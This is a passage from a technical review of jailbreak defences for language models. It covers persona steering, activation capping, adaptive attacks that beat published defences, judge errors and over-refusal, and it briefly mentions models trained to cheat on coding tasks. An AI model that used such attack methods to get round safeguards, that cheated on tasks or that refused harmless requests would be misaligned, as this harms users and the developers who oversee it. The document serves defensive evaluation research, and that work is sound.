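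Khursheed and colleagues also compared three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one presented the rules as binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived most of the rules from a broader value. The models trained on them behaved much alike after the harmful training. This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, but there Kutasov and colleagues put careful ethical reasoning into the training answers, and nothing afterwards rewarded the model for abandoning it. Reasons may help a model extend its rules to new cases and still fail to keep it from breaking them when it is rewarded for doing so.

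Some good behaviour survived. After separate training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks, but they cheated about half as often as the original model on text tasks unlike those in training. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' test of harmful fine-tuning, the damage also stayed fairly narrow.

This kind of attack requires control over the model's training, so a user who can only type prompts can't carry it out. The experiment also covered only one small model, with a single round of character training for each constitution. The result matters most for open models and for developers whose rewards might accidentally favour harmful answers. These developers would need to retest refusals after every later stage of training.

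### Holding the default persona in place

A developer can also correct the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors for this. To find the vector for a trait, the developer averages the activations over answers that show the trait and subtracts the average over answers that don't. The developer can then measure activations along this vector to estimate how strongly the model is showing the trait as it runs, and steer with the vector to strengthen or weaken the trait.

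Steering has side effects because it pushes every answer, even when nothing is wrong. Maiya and colleagues found that it sometimes produced exaggerated, barely coherent text. Steering towards a trait that sounds desirable can also reduce safety, as steering towards conscientiousness did in the Llama experiment.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked instead for a direction that distinguishes a model's assistant persona from all others. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for its role-played ones. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie near the assistant end, with bard and trickster at the other.

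Models can move along this axis without any attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to their usual position when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation between distance from the assistant end and harmful answers to the next question, and harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end. A model that has drifted isn't necessarily dangerous, though, since angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the assistant.

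Their remedy is activation capping, which steps in only when the activations move too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the limit. If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If a jailbreak moves the model to 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the model back to 5. Despite its name, the cap is a lower limit on how assistant-like the activations can be.

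The test used 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. Without capping, these jailbreaks got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a persona prompt got them 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, without a noticeable loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

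That is a large effect for a method that needs no retraining. But a 60% reduction from those starting rates leaves an ASR of roughly 26% to 35%, many times the rate for direct requests. An attacker who tried a handful of persona prompts would probably still find one that works.

New attacks might get past the cap more often. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and limits and chose the best using the same kind of persona jailbreaks they used to measure the headline figure. These jailbreaks are therefore not strictly unseen attacks, even though no training took place. They also came from an existing collection, so nobody had optimised them against the cap. The cap might do little against a GCG string that gets a harmful answer while the model still looks like an ordinary assistant by this measure.

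*The Assistant Axis* set its limits from English conversations, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that these limits don't transfer to other languages on Qwen3-32B. If a language's normal answers lie well above the English limit, an attacker can push the model further before the cap takes effect, and if they lie below it, the cap alters them unnecessarily. A company would have to set and test the limits separately for each language it supports.

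Capping suits a company that runs its own model and can change its activations. It offers no protection once someone downloads the weights, because they can run the model without the cap.

### Refusing in every persona

Character training and capping both try to keep a model in a safe persona. Persona-invariance training accepts that users will assign other roles and tries to make the model refuse in all of them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from the principle that the chance of a safe answer to a harmful request q should be about the same with a persona prompt p as without it:

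P(safe answer | p, q) ≈ P(safe answer | q).

An attacking program first evolves persona prompts by combining and rewriting the most successful ones. It also credits a prompt when its descendants succeed, so that a promising line isn't lost after one weak generation. The defence then compares the model's answers with and without these personas, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

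Suppose the model refuses a plain request 97% of the time and the same request in a villain's role 10% of the time. Counting only refusal and compliance, the divergence is

0.97 log(0.97/0.10) + 0.03 log(0.03/0.90) ≈ 2.1.

If training raises the second refusal rate to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The behaviour on the plain request is a fixed target, much as in Han and colleagues' consistency training. The full loss also includes preference training on safe and harmful answers, and fine-tuning on ordinary tasks to limit over-refusal. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li, Wen and colleagues report that the defence significantly reduces the success rate of persona attacks while preserving general ability.

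The method addresses persona jailbreaks more directly than anything else in this section, but it doesn't reduce the need for harmful data. Its training set contains 20,000 preference pairs on harmful requests, half of them combined with one of 100 evolved personas, and 15,000 harmless examples. A developer with few harmful prompts could try the same comparison on a much smaller set. Like consistency training, this would still depend on the model refusing the plain request.

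## Testing on attacks absent from training

A developer who has trained a model by any of these methods still has to find out how it handles jailbreaks that were not used in training. Most published tests measure this only partly. Some researchers took their test attacks from the same collection as their training attacks, and others may have looked at the test results while choosing their settings. A stricter test takes little extra work, but the developer has to plan most of it before training starts.

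### A test procedure

1. Choose the attack families for the final test before training, and write the choice down.
2. Choose the training settings and the stopping point using other attack families and other harmful prompts.
3. Train a second model on harmful prompts, beginning from the same starting model, and stop when it has lost about as much utility as the first.
4. Run the held-out attacks on the starting model and on both trained models, with the same number of attempts against each, and report every attack separately.
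5. Ask people who know how the defence works to design attacks against it.

Holding out whole families of attacks is important because attacks within a family are similar. A developer who tunes a defence on PAIR and then tests it on TAP, which works in the same way, learns little about how the defence handles new kinds of attack. The five jailbreak methods in the LPA papers belong to only three families.

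In *DARWIN* (2026), researchers trained a guard model, which screens for jailbreaks, against an attacking program that kept inventing new strategies. They then tested the guard on attack families absent from training. These attacks got past it 54% of the time when the attacker's pool held 50 strategies and 26% of the time when the pool had grown to 200, so more variety in training helped against unseen attacks. A guard trained against a fixed pool of 50 strategies let through 49%.

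Training on ordinary harmful prompts can also protect a model against unseen attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads. It rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful prompts, GCG strings and jailbreaks written by people, and 96.4% when trained on the plain harmful prompts alone. So if a model trained without harmful prompts resists new jailbreaks, a developer can only tell whether that method generalises better by also training a model on harmful prompts and comparing the two.

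Allowing the same number of attempts with and without a defence keeps the comparison fair, since almost any defence looks better against an attacker who gives up early. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives attacks the same query budget in both cases. It also cites two earlier comparisons, one covering 19 attacks and 9 defences, that found no defence was best overall. Averaging results over attacks can therefore hide an attack that a particular defence handles badly.

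### LPA on six new datasets

Le and colleagues' main evidence that LPA generalises well is a comparison of Llama 3 before and after LPA on six collections of harmful requests. They report a "misclassification rate", which they don't define but which presumably means the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse.

| Dataset | Starting model | After LPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotAnswer | 9.9% | 4.4% |
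| HEx-PHI | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| JBBBehaviours | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Average of all six | 6.9% | 2.6% |

The claim that LPA is 2.6 times better comes from dividing the two failure rates, 6.9% and 2.6%. Le and colleagues also describe this as "2.6× better refusal rates", which is misleading. If all the answers that weren't failures were refusals, the refusal rate rose from 93.1% to 97.4%, a factor of about 1.05. Still, cutting the share of failures by more than half is a worthwhile improvement on a model that Meta had already trained to refuse.

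But the datasets mostly contain plain requests, so they test new topics rather than new attack families. PoliteHarmBench may be an exception, since its name suggests that it contains polite rewordings of HarmBench prompts. Those would be a useful test because Xhonneux and colleagues' models tended to accept requests that began with "Could you please". A separate result for PoliteHarmBench would therefore be more informative here than the average.

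Le and colleagues also compare LPA only with the starting model on the six datasets. They conclude that training on personality generalises better than training on specific behaviours, but they don't report results for LAT or CAT. LAT had a lower ASR than LPA on HarmBench's direct requests, so it might well have done better on these plain requests too. The result supports the claim that LPA adds to Llama 3's existing refusals, but not the claim that personality statements generalise better than harmful prompts.

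### Small samples and repeated attempts

The fall from 3.0% to 0.0% on JBBBehaviours looks like the most complete success in the table. However, the dataset has only 100 harmful prompts, so the model went from three failures to none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent prompts is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

The chance of seeing zero failures in 100 is 5% when the true failure rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03. Zero failures in 100 is therefore compatible with a true rate near 3%, the starting model's observed rate.

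Both models answered the same prompts, which allows a second check. If the models were equally safe and each of the three failures were equally likely to come from either one, all three would come from the starting model with probability 0.5³, or one in eight. The JBBBehaviours result alone is therefore weak evidence. The overall improvement is more convincing because results on the other datasets in the table all moved in the same direction.

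Even a true rate of 3% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 3% of the time succeeds at least once in 50 independent attempts with probability

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

For LPA, the balanced Llama 3 model's ASR under PAIR is 3%, which can mean two different things. If each harmful prompt has a 3% chance of working on each attempt, a patient attacker will usually succeed. If three prompts in 100 always work and the other 97 never do, repeating a failed prompt gains nothing. One answer per prompt isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but a tester can collect, say, 50 answers per prompt and report the share of prompts that worked at least once.

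### Attacks designed to beat the defence

Merzouk and colleagues report optimising GCG and AutoPrompt against the defended model, but they don't say whether they did the same for AutoDAN, PAIR or TAP. In their limitations section, they call the evaluation "only partially adaptive" and say they built no attack aimed at LPA itself, such as one targeting its self-assessment framing.

Stronger attacks could produce very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks chosen and tuned for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just fooling the scoring system.

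One of the defences was a system prompt that its developers had optimised to block jailbreaks, and the strongest attack on it reached an ASR of 98%. Two others are meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

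Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail but show little about how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. Their paper predates both LPA papers, so LPA was not among the 12 defences they tested. But they criticise evaluations that, like LPA's, run standard algorithms such as GCG without adapting them to the defence. Most defences with similar early results later failed, so it is reasonable to expect LPA's ASR to rise under a test like theirs, perhaps by a lot.

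Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, is fairly similar to LPA because it also trains a model through its activations. It teaches the model to produce nonsense when unsafe content comes up. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Schwinn and Geisler raised the ASR to 100% on both released models with only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack altered the model's embeddings, so it requires access to the weights. This is a realistic threat to open models, which both LPA papers use.

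Researchers have begun adaptive tests of other defences that use no jailbreak examples. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates the activations that jailbreaks cause and trains a correction for them, an approach similar to LAT. Against six families of jailbreak, the method did about as well as earlier defences. The researchers then used GCG to optimise attacks against the defended model, and these succeeded much less often than on the undefended model. This is encouraging, but GCG is again a standard algorithm, and an attack that works well on one defence may do badly on another.

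*Safety Instincts* (2025) reduces the data further by training on prompts without labels. The researchers report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way blocked an average of 99.6% of attacks across 20 attack methods, 17.9 points more than the starting model. It blocked more than 99% of attacks for 19 of the methods and just over 90% for the hardest, a random search. An attacker who can choose a method would use the random search, so its attack success rate of close to 10% is more relevant than the 0.4% average.

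Adaptive testing takes skill and time, and a developer may not manage it for every defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets a good example by disclosing such a gap. The researchers used an attacker who knows the defence in every case except one, and they say they couldn't build an adaptive attack on the remaining defence within their budget.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these percentages depend on how accurately an automatic judge, such as HarmBench's classifier, identifies harmful answers. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked such judges against human ratings. They gave four open models 100 HarmBench prompts, both directly and through four kinds of attack. An automatic judge flagged answers that looked harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of those answers were actually harmful.

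The researchers then tested four well-known judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

These figures make the judges look worse than they would be in ordinary use. Every answer in the sample had already convinced one judge that it was harmful, so the sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. But the flagged answers are the ones that determine the ASR, so the errors still matter. Schwinn and colleagues propose a simple correction:

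corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision,

where precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. If a judge reports an ASR of 60% and people agree with half of its positive verdicts, the corrected ASR is 30%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction. That attack samples a very large number of answers for each prompt, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

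False alarms can't explain LPA's scores of zero, because the judge flagged nothing there. But they could exaggerate the improvement by making the starting model look worse than it was. For the defended model, the more worrying error is a harmful answer that the judge misses. Schwinn and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happens, because people read only the answers that the first judge had flagged. They also didn't test adversarially trained models, whose answers may be unusual enough to cause more judging errors.

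*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared its scoring system with human labels on 600 answers, including many that the automatic judges had passed as safe. The system uses three separate ratings, one of which compares the answer with a list of the harmful details it would need to contain. It matched the human labels on 89.0% of the answers, wrongly flagging 2.3% of the harmless ones and missing 23.6% of the harmful ones.

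A different judge would make different errors, but the second figure gives a rough idea of how much they could matter. Zero flagged answers in 100 puts an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of flagged answers. If the judge misses 23.6% of harmful answers, the limit on the true rate rises to

0.03 / (1 − 0.236) ≈ 0.039.

That is a small change, but the risk is greater if training has changed the model's style, because the judge may then miss far more. Merzouk and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that human annotators check some of their results. A developer should have people read all the flagged answers, which are few for a good defence, and a random sample of the rest.

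### Changing the system prompt

An ASR also depends on the system prompt used in the test. Companies that build on a model usually write their own, for instance telling it to act as a tutor or a translator. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions affect jailbreaks. They optimised each jailbreak against a model in its default state, then sent the same text to the model under five system prompts, each describing a personality with one of the Big Five traits. Unlike the harmful persona prompts in OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, these prompts had nothing to do with safety.

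Across three attacks and seven models, at least one personality prompt made the jailbreaks more successful than in the default state in 18 of the 21 combinations. Some of the changes were large. The figures below are attack success rates (ASRs) for LAA, an attack that uses the probabilities a model gives to each token.

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 2% | 90% |
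| Openness | 14% | 82% |
| Conscientiousness | 58% | 86% |
| Extraversion | 16% | 38% |
| Agreeableness | 10% | 52% |
| Neuroticism | 44% | 72% |

Each figure comes from 50 harmful prompts, so the conscientious personality raised the number of successful attacks on Llama 2 from 1 to 29, too large a change to be due to chance. If Llama 2 had been tested only in its default state, it would have seemed almost immune to this attack.

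LPA also trains for conscientiousness, but the result doesn't mean that LPA makes Llama 2 less safe. The same prompt raised Llama 2's ASR by only 4 points under PAIR and not at all under AutoDAN, and slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR under LAA. Park and colleagues conclude that no trait is safe or unsafe in itself, and that its effect depends on the combination of model, attack and prompt.

Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Llama-2-13B had a default ASR of 14%, and 15 role prompts from a popular public collection changed it by between −10 and +50 points. A prompt for a philosophy tutor caused the largest increase and one for an engineer who improves software performance caused the largest decrease, effects that would be hard to predict from the wording.

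Park and colleagues suggest measuring a model's stability as

1 − 2 × standard deviation of the ASR across system prompts.

For Llama-2-7B in the table, the standard deviation is 0.20, so the stability is 0.60. A model that always fails is perfectly stable, so a high stability score doesn't show that a model is safe. Vicuna-7B, for example, scored 0.977 with ASRs between 94% and 98%. For a safety decision, the highest ASR across the system prompts would be more useful.

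Merzouk and colleagues tested LPA under only one short system prompt, so their low ASRs apply to that condition. A developer could repeat the final test under ten or so realistic system prompts without any retraining. It would make sense to include prompts that customers already use, and to optimise the attacks afresh under each one, as an attacker would. Park and colleagues kept their jailbreaks fixed, so their figures may understate what an attacker could achieve under the weakest prompt.

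### Deployed systems in July 2026

The LPA experiments use small open models with no other protection. FAR.AI's leaderboard is the most detailed recent comparison of the latest commercial models. Timm and colleagues wrote requests for serious help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They then built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

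The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together. The last column gives their estimate of what an attacker with the researchers' tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
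| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be sampling error. The attacker's skill also matters a lot, since only 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert didn't adjust the combinations for any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

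As with LPA's zero in 100, finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations doesn't show that universal jailbreaks don't exist. Their true share could still be about 0.3%, or some 300,000 of the more than 100 million combinations the techniques allow. The lack of successes among the 500 expert combinations makes such a large number less likely but doesn't rule it out.

All of the attacks were also static, meaning the testers fixed them in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live target, such as GCG, because these cost too much to run at this scale, though they note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A few days later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper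 and Gleave (2026) wrote that the safeguards on frontier models are not robust and that researchers keep finding ways around them. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so the leaderboard's publisher doesn't regard the two best models as secure.

Some systems have still become much harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that his team had jailbroken every system it tested, but that the time this took for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributed the improvement to engineering investment and found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

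Much of that engineering lies outside harmlessness training. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and answers, and can monitor the model's written reasoning or activations for signs of harmful help. If the model agrees to a harmful request, a filter may still block the answer. Timm and colleagues link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Their examples are the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and the safeguards that OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT Agent that July.

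The leaderboard therefore compares whole systems and can't show how well any of the four models was trained to refuse. Two companies could train their models equally well and get very different results because one has better filters. Filters, like activation capping, protect a model only while the company controls how people use it. Davies found open models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. To measure what training contributes, a company would have to run the same attacks in a private test with its other safeguards switched off.

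## Checking for needless refusals and lost ability

A model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" has an ASR of zero against every attack, including adaptive attacks and those from unseen families. It is also useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*. A defence that makes a model more reluctant to answer moves it closer to this extreme, so a low ASR means little until the developer has also tested the model on harmless prompts.

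Refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) or answer them less well than before. Most standard tests of ability measure only the second problem.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also contains 200 dangerous questions, made by changing as few words as possible, such as replacing the process with a person. If a model refuses both versions, it is probably reacting to the word "kill".

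Röttger and colleagues separated full refusals from partial ones by hand, counting a refusal as partial when the model objects but still answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without Meta's original system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Over-refusal therefore depends on the system prompt, as the ASR does. A developer should measure both with the same system prompt.

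XSTest has become too easy for many newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into several harmless prompts on similar subjects, and three other models then voted on whether the results were harmless. The final set has 80,000 prompts, including OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of about 1,000 that several of the largest or newest models refused. One example is a request for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered.

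Because of this selection, refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard are much higher than they would be in everyday use. Some of the prompts may also deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful, and the share is probably higher in the hard subset, since a harmful prompt is more likely to make several models refuse. A developer shouldn't aim for zero refusals, but should compare the trained model's refusal rate with the starting model's on the same prompts.

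### Two very different results for LPA

Merzouk and colleagues ran OR-Bench-Hard on Qwen3-8B, using a language model to judge the answers. They counted an answer as a refusal if it declined the question, even if it offered an alternative.

| Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompts refused, of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | about 530 |
| LPA | about 660 |
| LAT | about 990 |

They reasoned that if LPA worked by making the model refuse more in general, over-refusal should rise in proportion to the fall in ASR. They rejected this explanation because LPA refused far fewer harmless prompts than LAT at a similarly low ASR, but they acknowledged that 13 percentage points is a real drawback.

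The result rules out blanket refusal, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate increase in strictness, because most of HarmBench's direct requests are blatantly harmful. A model might need to become only a little stricter to refuse nearly all of them, and it would still answer many borderline prompts. The starting model answered about 470 of the harmless prompts, and the LPA model refused at least 130 (28%) of those.

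As a control, the researchers could give the starting model increasingly cautious system prompts until its ASR on direct requests matched LPA's, then count its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Cui and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers made GPT-3.5 Turbo reject around 35% more harmful prompts and around 55% more harmless ones. If LPA led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than cautious system prompts did at the same ASR, it would be doing something better than making the model more cautious overall.

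The May paper's result is much worse for LPA. Le and colleagues report that LPA refuses 97.3% of OR-Bench-Hard and LAT refuses 99.6%, and they describe this as "better calibration between safety and helpfulness". At these rates, LPA answers 27 of 1,000 harmless prompts and LAT answers 4. The difference is probably not due to chance, but both models would refuse almost all borderline questions.

Le and colleagues also leave out the starting model's refusal rate, so readers can't tell how many of the refusals LPA caused. In Cui and colleagues' own tests, Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of these prompts and Llama-2-7B refused 87.4%. The May paper doesn't specify which model its over-refusal figures describe, but the results around them are for Llama 3. If the two set-ups are comparable, LPA reduced the number of prompts that Llama 3 answers from about 307 to 27. But if Le and colleagues' starting model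 already refused 97%, LPA didn't increase over-refusal. They could settle this by running the starting model on the same prompts.

It is hard to say why LPA's rate is 66% in one paper and 97.3% in the other, since the models, statements and training lengths all differ. Merzouk and colleagues also trained Llama 3 with LPA, but they report OR-Bench results only for Qwen3-8B. A Llama 3 result would show whether the July version of LPA causes less over-refusal or whether Qwen3-8B is less prone to it.

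An overall refusal rate can also hide large differences between subjects. Cui and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B refused 33% of the harmless prompts related to sex and 90% of those related to self-harm. A company building a mental-health service would care much more about the self-harm figure than about the average. Neither LPA paper reports refusal rates by subject.

### The utility claims against the tables

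Le and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that LPA's worst loss of performance is 0.9%, compared with 8% to 87% for earlier methods. Each cell in the table below gives scores from 0 to 1 for the starting model, the balanced version of LPA, and LAT, in that order.

| Test | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's harmless prompts | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.13 |
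| MMLU | 0.630 / 0.614 / 0.613 | 0.464 / 0.464 / 0.438 |
| GSM8K | 0.754 / 0.737 / 0.458 | 0.244 / 0.243 / 0.077 |
| MT-Bench | 0.794 / 0.734 / 0.763 | 0.632 / 0.618 / 0.189 |

On Llama 3, LPA lowered scores by 7.6% on MT-Bench, 2.5% on MMLU and 2.3% on GSM8K. LAT lowered the GSM8K score far more but the MT-Bench score less, so whether LPA preserves utility better than LAT depends on the test. LPA slightly raised TruthfulQA scores.

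The 0.9% figure may come from the first row alone. LAT scored 0.92 and 0.13 on HarmBench's harmless prompts, which means failure rates of 8% and 87%, exactly the range that Le and colleagues give for earlier methods. LPA's score of 0.99 on Llama 3 would mean a failure rate of about 1%, or 0.9% before rounding. If so, the figure covers only one model, and the same calculation gives 21% for LPA on Llama 2. Nearly all of that 21% was there before LPA, since the starting model scored only 0.78.

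On Llama 2, LPA left every score almost unchanged, while LAT's scores collapsed. This is limited evidence in LPA's favour, because LPA also barely lowered Llama 2's attack success rate, and training that changes a model's refusals so little would be expected to leave its other behaviour alone.

LAT's collapse to 13% may not be typical of the method either. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model with LAT, it complied with 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 97.6% for the starting model. They used different prompts, which GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones, and they counted refusals by looking for typical phrases. Those differences seem too small to explain the gap. More likely, the LAT model in the May paper was trained more harshly or less successfully.

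### Why multiple-choice tests miss refusals

The July paper's LAT model kept its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA but refused 99% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky. Merzouk and colleagues explain that the questions in the first three benchmarks are plainly harmless, so a model that refuses anything risky-sounding can still answer them.

Scoring can also hide refusals, because many multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of letting it write an answer. Suppose the correct option is B, and the model gives a probability of 0.98 to starting its reply with "Sorry", 0.012 to "B" and 0.008 to the other three letters together. The program compares only the letters, picks B and marks the question correct, even though a user who asked the same question would almost certainly get a refusal.

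Xhonneux and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a model can refuse most requests in chat and still do well on MMLU. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. MMLU's standard set-up leaves these markers out, so the model doesn't behave as it does in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues recommend taking this into account whenever a paper tests safety and utility on the same model. An easy check is to turn the markers on and count how many MMLU questions the model refuses.

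Even a test designed to detect over-refusal can miss it if the prompts are too easy. Yu and colleagues ran 100 XSTest prompts on the Llama 3 LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and it complied with 98.0% of them, slightly more than the starting model's 97.2%. XSTest therefore showed no over-refusal caused by LAT, whereas the May and July papers both found that their LAT models refused nearly all of OR-Bench-Hard. These are different LAT models, but a single model could easily produce both results by answering clearly harmless questions and refusing borderline ones. XSTest did detect over-refusal in Mistral-7B, where continuous adversarial training lowered compliance from 92.4% to 83.6%.

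Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's writing. The overfit version of LPA lowered Llama 3's MMLU score only from 0.630 to 0.607, but the model's MT-Bench score, which depends on written conversation, fell from 0.794 to 0.467. Le and colleagues chose models using a rule that limited only the loss on MMLU, so the rule could not detect this damage.

### Comparing at equal ASR or equal utility

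Longer training usually lowers the ASR but also reduces utility somewhat, so each method produces checkpoints with different balances of the two. A researcher who picks one checkpoint per method can make either method look better. For example, a researcher would learn little about the methods themselves by comparing the overfit LPA version of Llama 3 with an early LAT checkpoint.

A fair comparison holds either ASR or utility fixed and compares methods on the other. For example, if two methods both have an ASR of 5%, the better one is the one that has lost less utility. Merzouk and colleagues fixed utility when they compared LPA with LAT, and fixed ASR when they compared versions of LPA.

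But whether two checkpoints have "equal utility" depends on the tests used. The July checkpoints scored similarly on three benchmarks that barely measure refusals, yet they refused 66% and 99% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Comparing the ASRs of LPA and LAT checkpoints that each refuse about 60% of OR-Bench-Hard would be more informative. The published figures don't rule out that an earlier LAT checkpoint refuses far fewer harmless prompts and has a modestly higher ASR.

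### Combining both errors in one score

Developers often want a single number for choosing between models. Let S be the share of harmful prompts that get no harmful answer (1 − ASR), and let A be the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of how over-refusal arises in safety training, averages the two error rates, 1 − S and 1 − A, which is equivalent to averaging S and A. A model that refuses everything then scores 50%, which is far too high.

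*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean instead. For two quantities it is

score = 2SA / (S + A).

The score is zero if either S or A is zero, however high the other is.

Here is the calculation for Llama 3, with S taken from the May paper's results for direct requests. "Ordinary" prompts are HarmBench's harmless ones, and "hard" prompts are from OR-Bench-Hard. The last column is only an illustration, because the starting model's figure for hard prompts comes from a separate test by Cui and colleagues, and the other two figures in that column assume that the May paper's over-refusal rates are for Llama 3.

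| Llama 3 | S | A, ordinary | Score, ordinary | A, hard | Score, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 83% | 99% | 90.3% | 30.7% | 44.8% |
| LPA | 95% | 99% | 97.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| LAT | 100% | 92% | 95.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

By ASR alone, LAT ranks first and the starting model last. With ordinary harmless prompts included, LPA moves ahead of LAT. With hard prompts, the ASR ranking is reversed, and the starting model is far ahead. A plain average of S and the hard A would give 57% for the starting model, 50% for LAT and 49% for LPA, which puts LAT back ahead of LPA even though LAT answers almost none of the hard prompts.

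The choice of harmless prompts and formula therefore determines which method scores highest. OR-Bench-Hard is deliberately extreme, and giving it the same weight as harmful requests makes sense only for a service that gets many borderline questions. Most developers would do better to build the harmless set from their own users' requests, add some hard prompts, and publish S and A next to the combined score.

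The harmful and harmless prompts should also resemble each other, so that the score reflects how well the model tells them apart. OR-Bench includes 600 harmful prompts for this purpose. *CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of preference training, reports results on both the harmful and harmless prompts. Neither LPA paper reports results on the harmful ones.

### Warning signs

A developer can look for most of these problems in an afternoon, and the starting model should go through every test as well.

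| Warning sign | Measurement that reveals it |
| --- | --- |
| The ASR is near zero, with no figures for harmless prompts | Refusal rates on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard |
| Over-refusal figures cover only the trained models | The starting model's refusal rate on the same prompts, with the same judge and system prompt |
| All the utility tests are multiple choice | MT-Bench or another test with written answers, and a count of refusals on MMLU with the chat markers on |
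| The model refuses simple commands | Harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story" |
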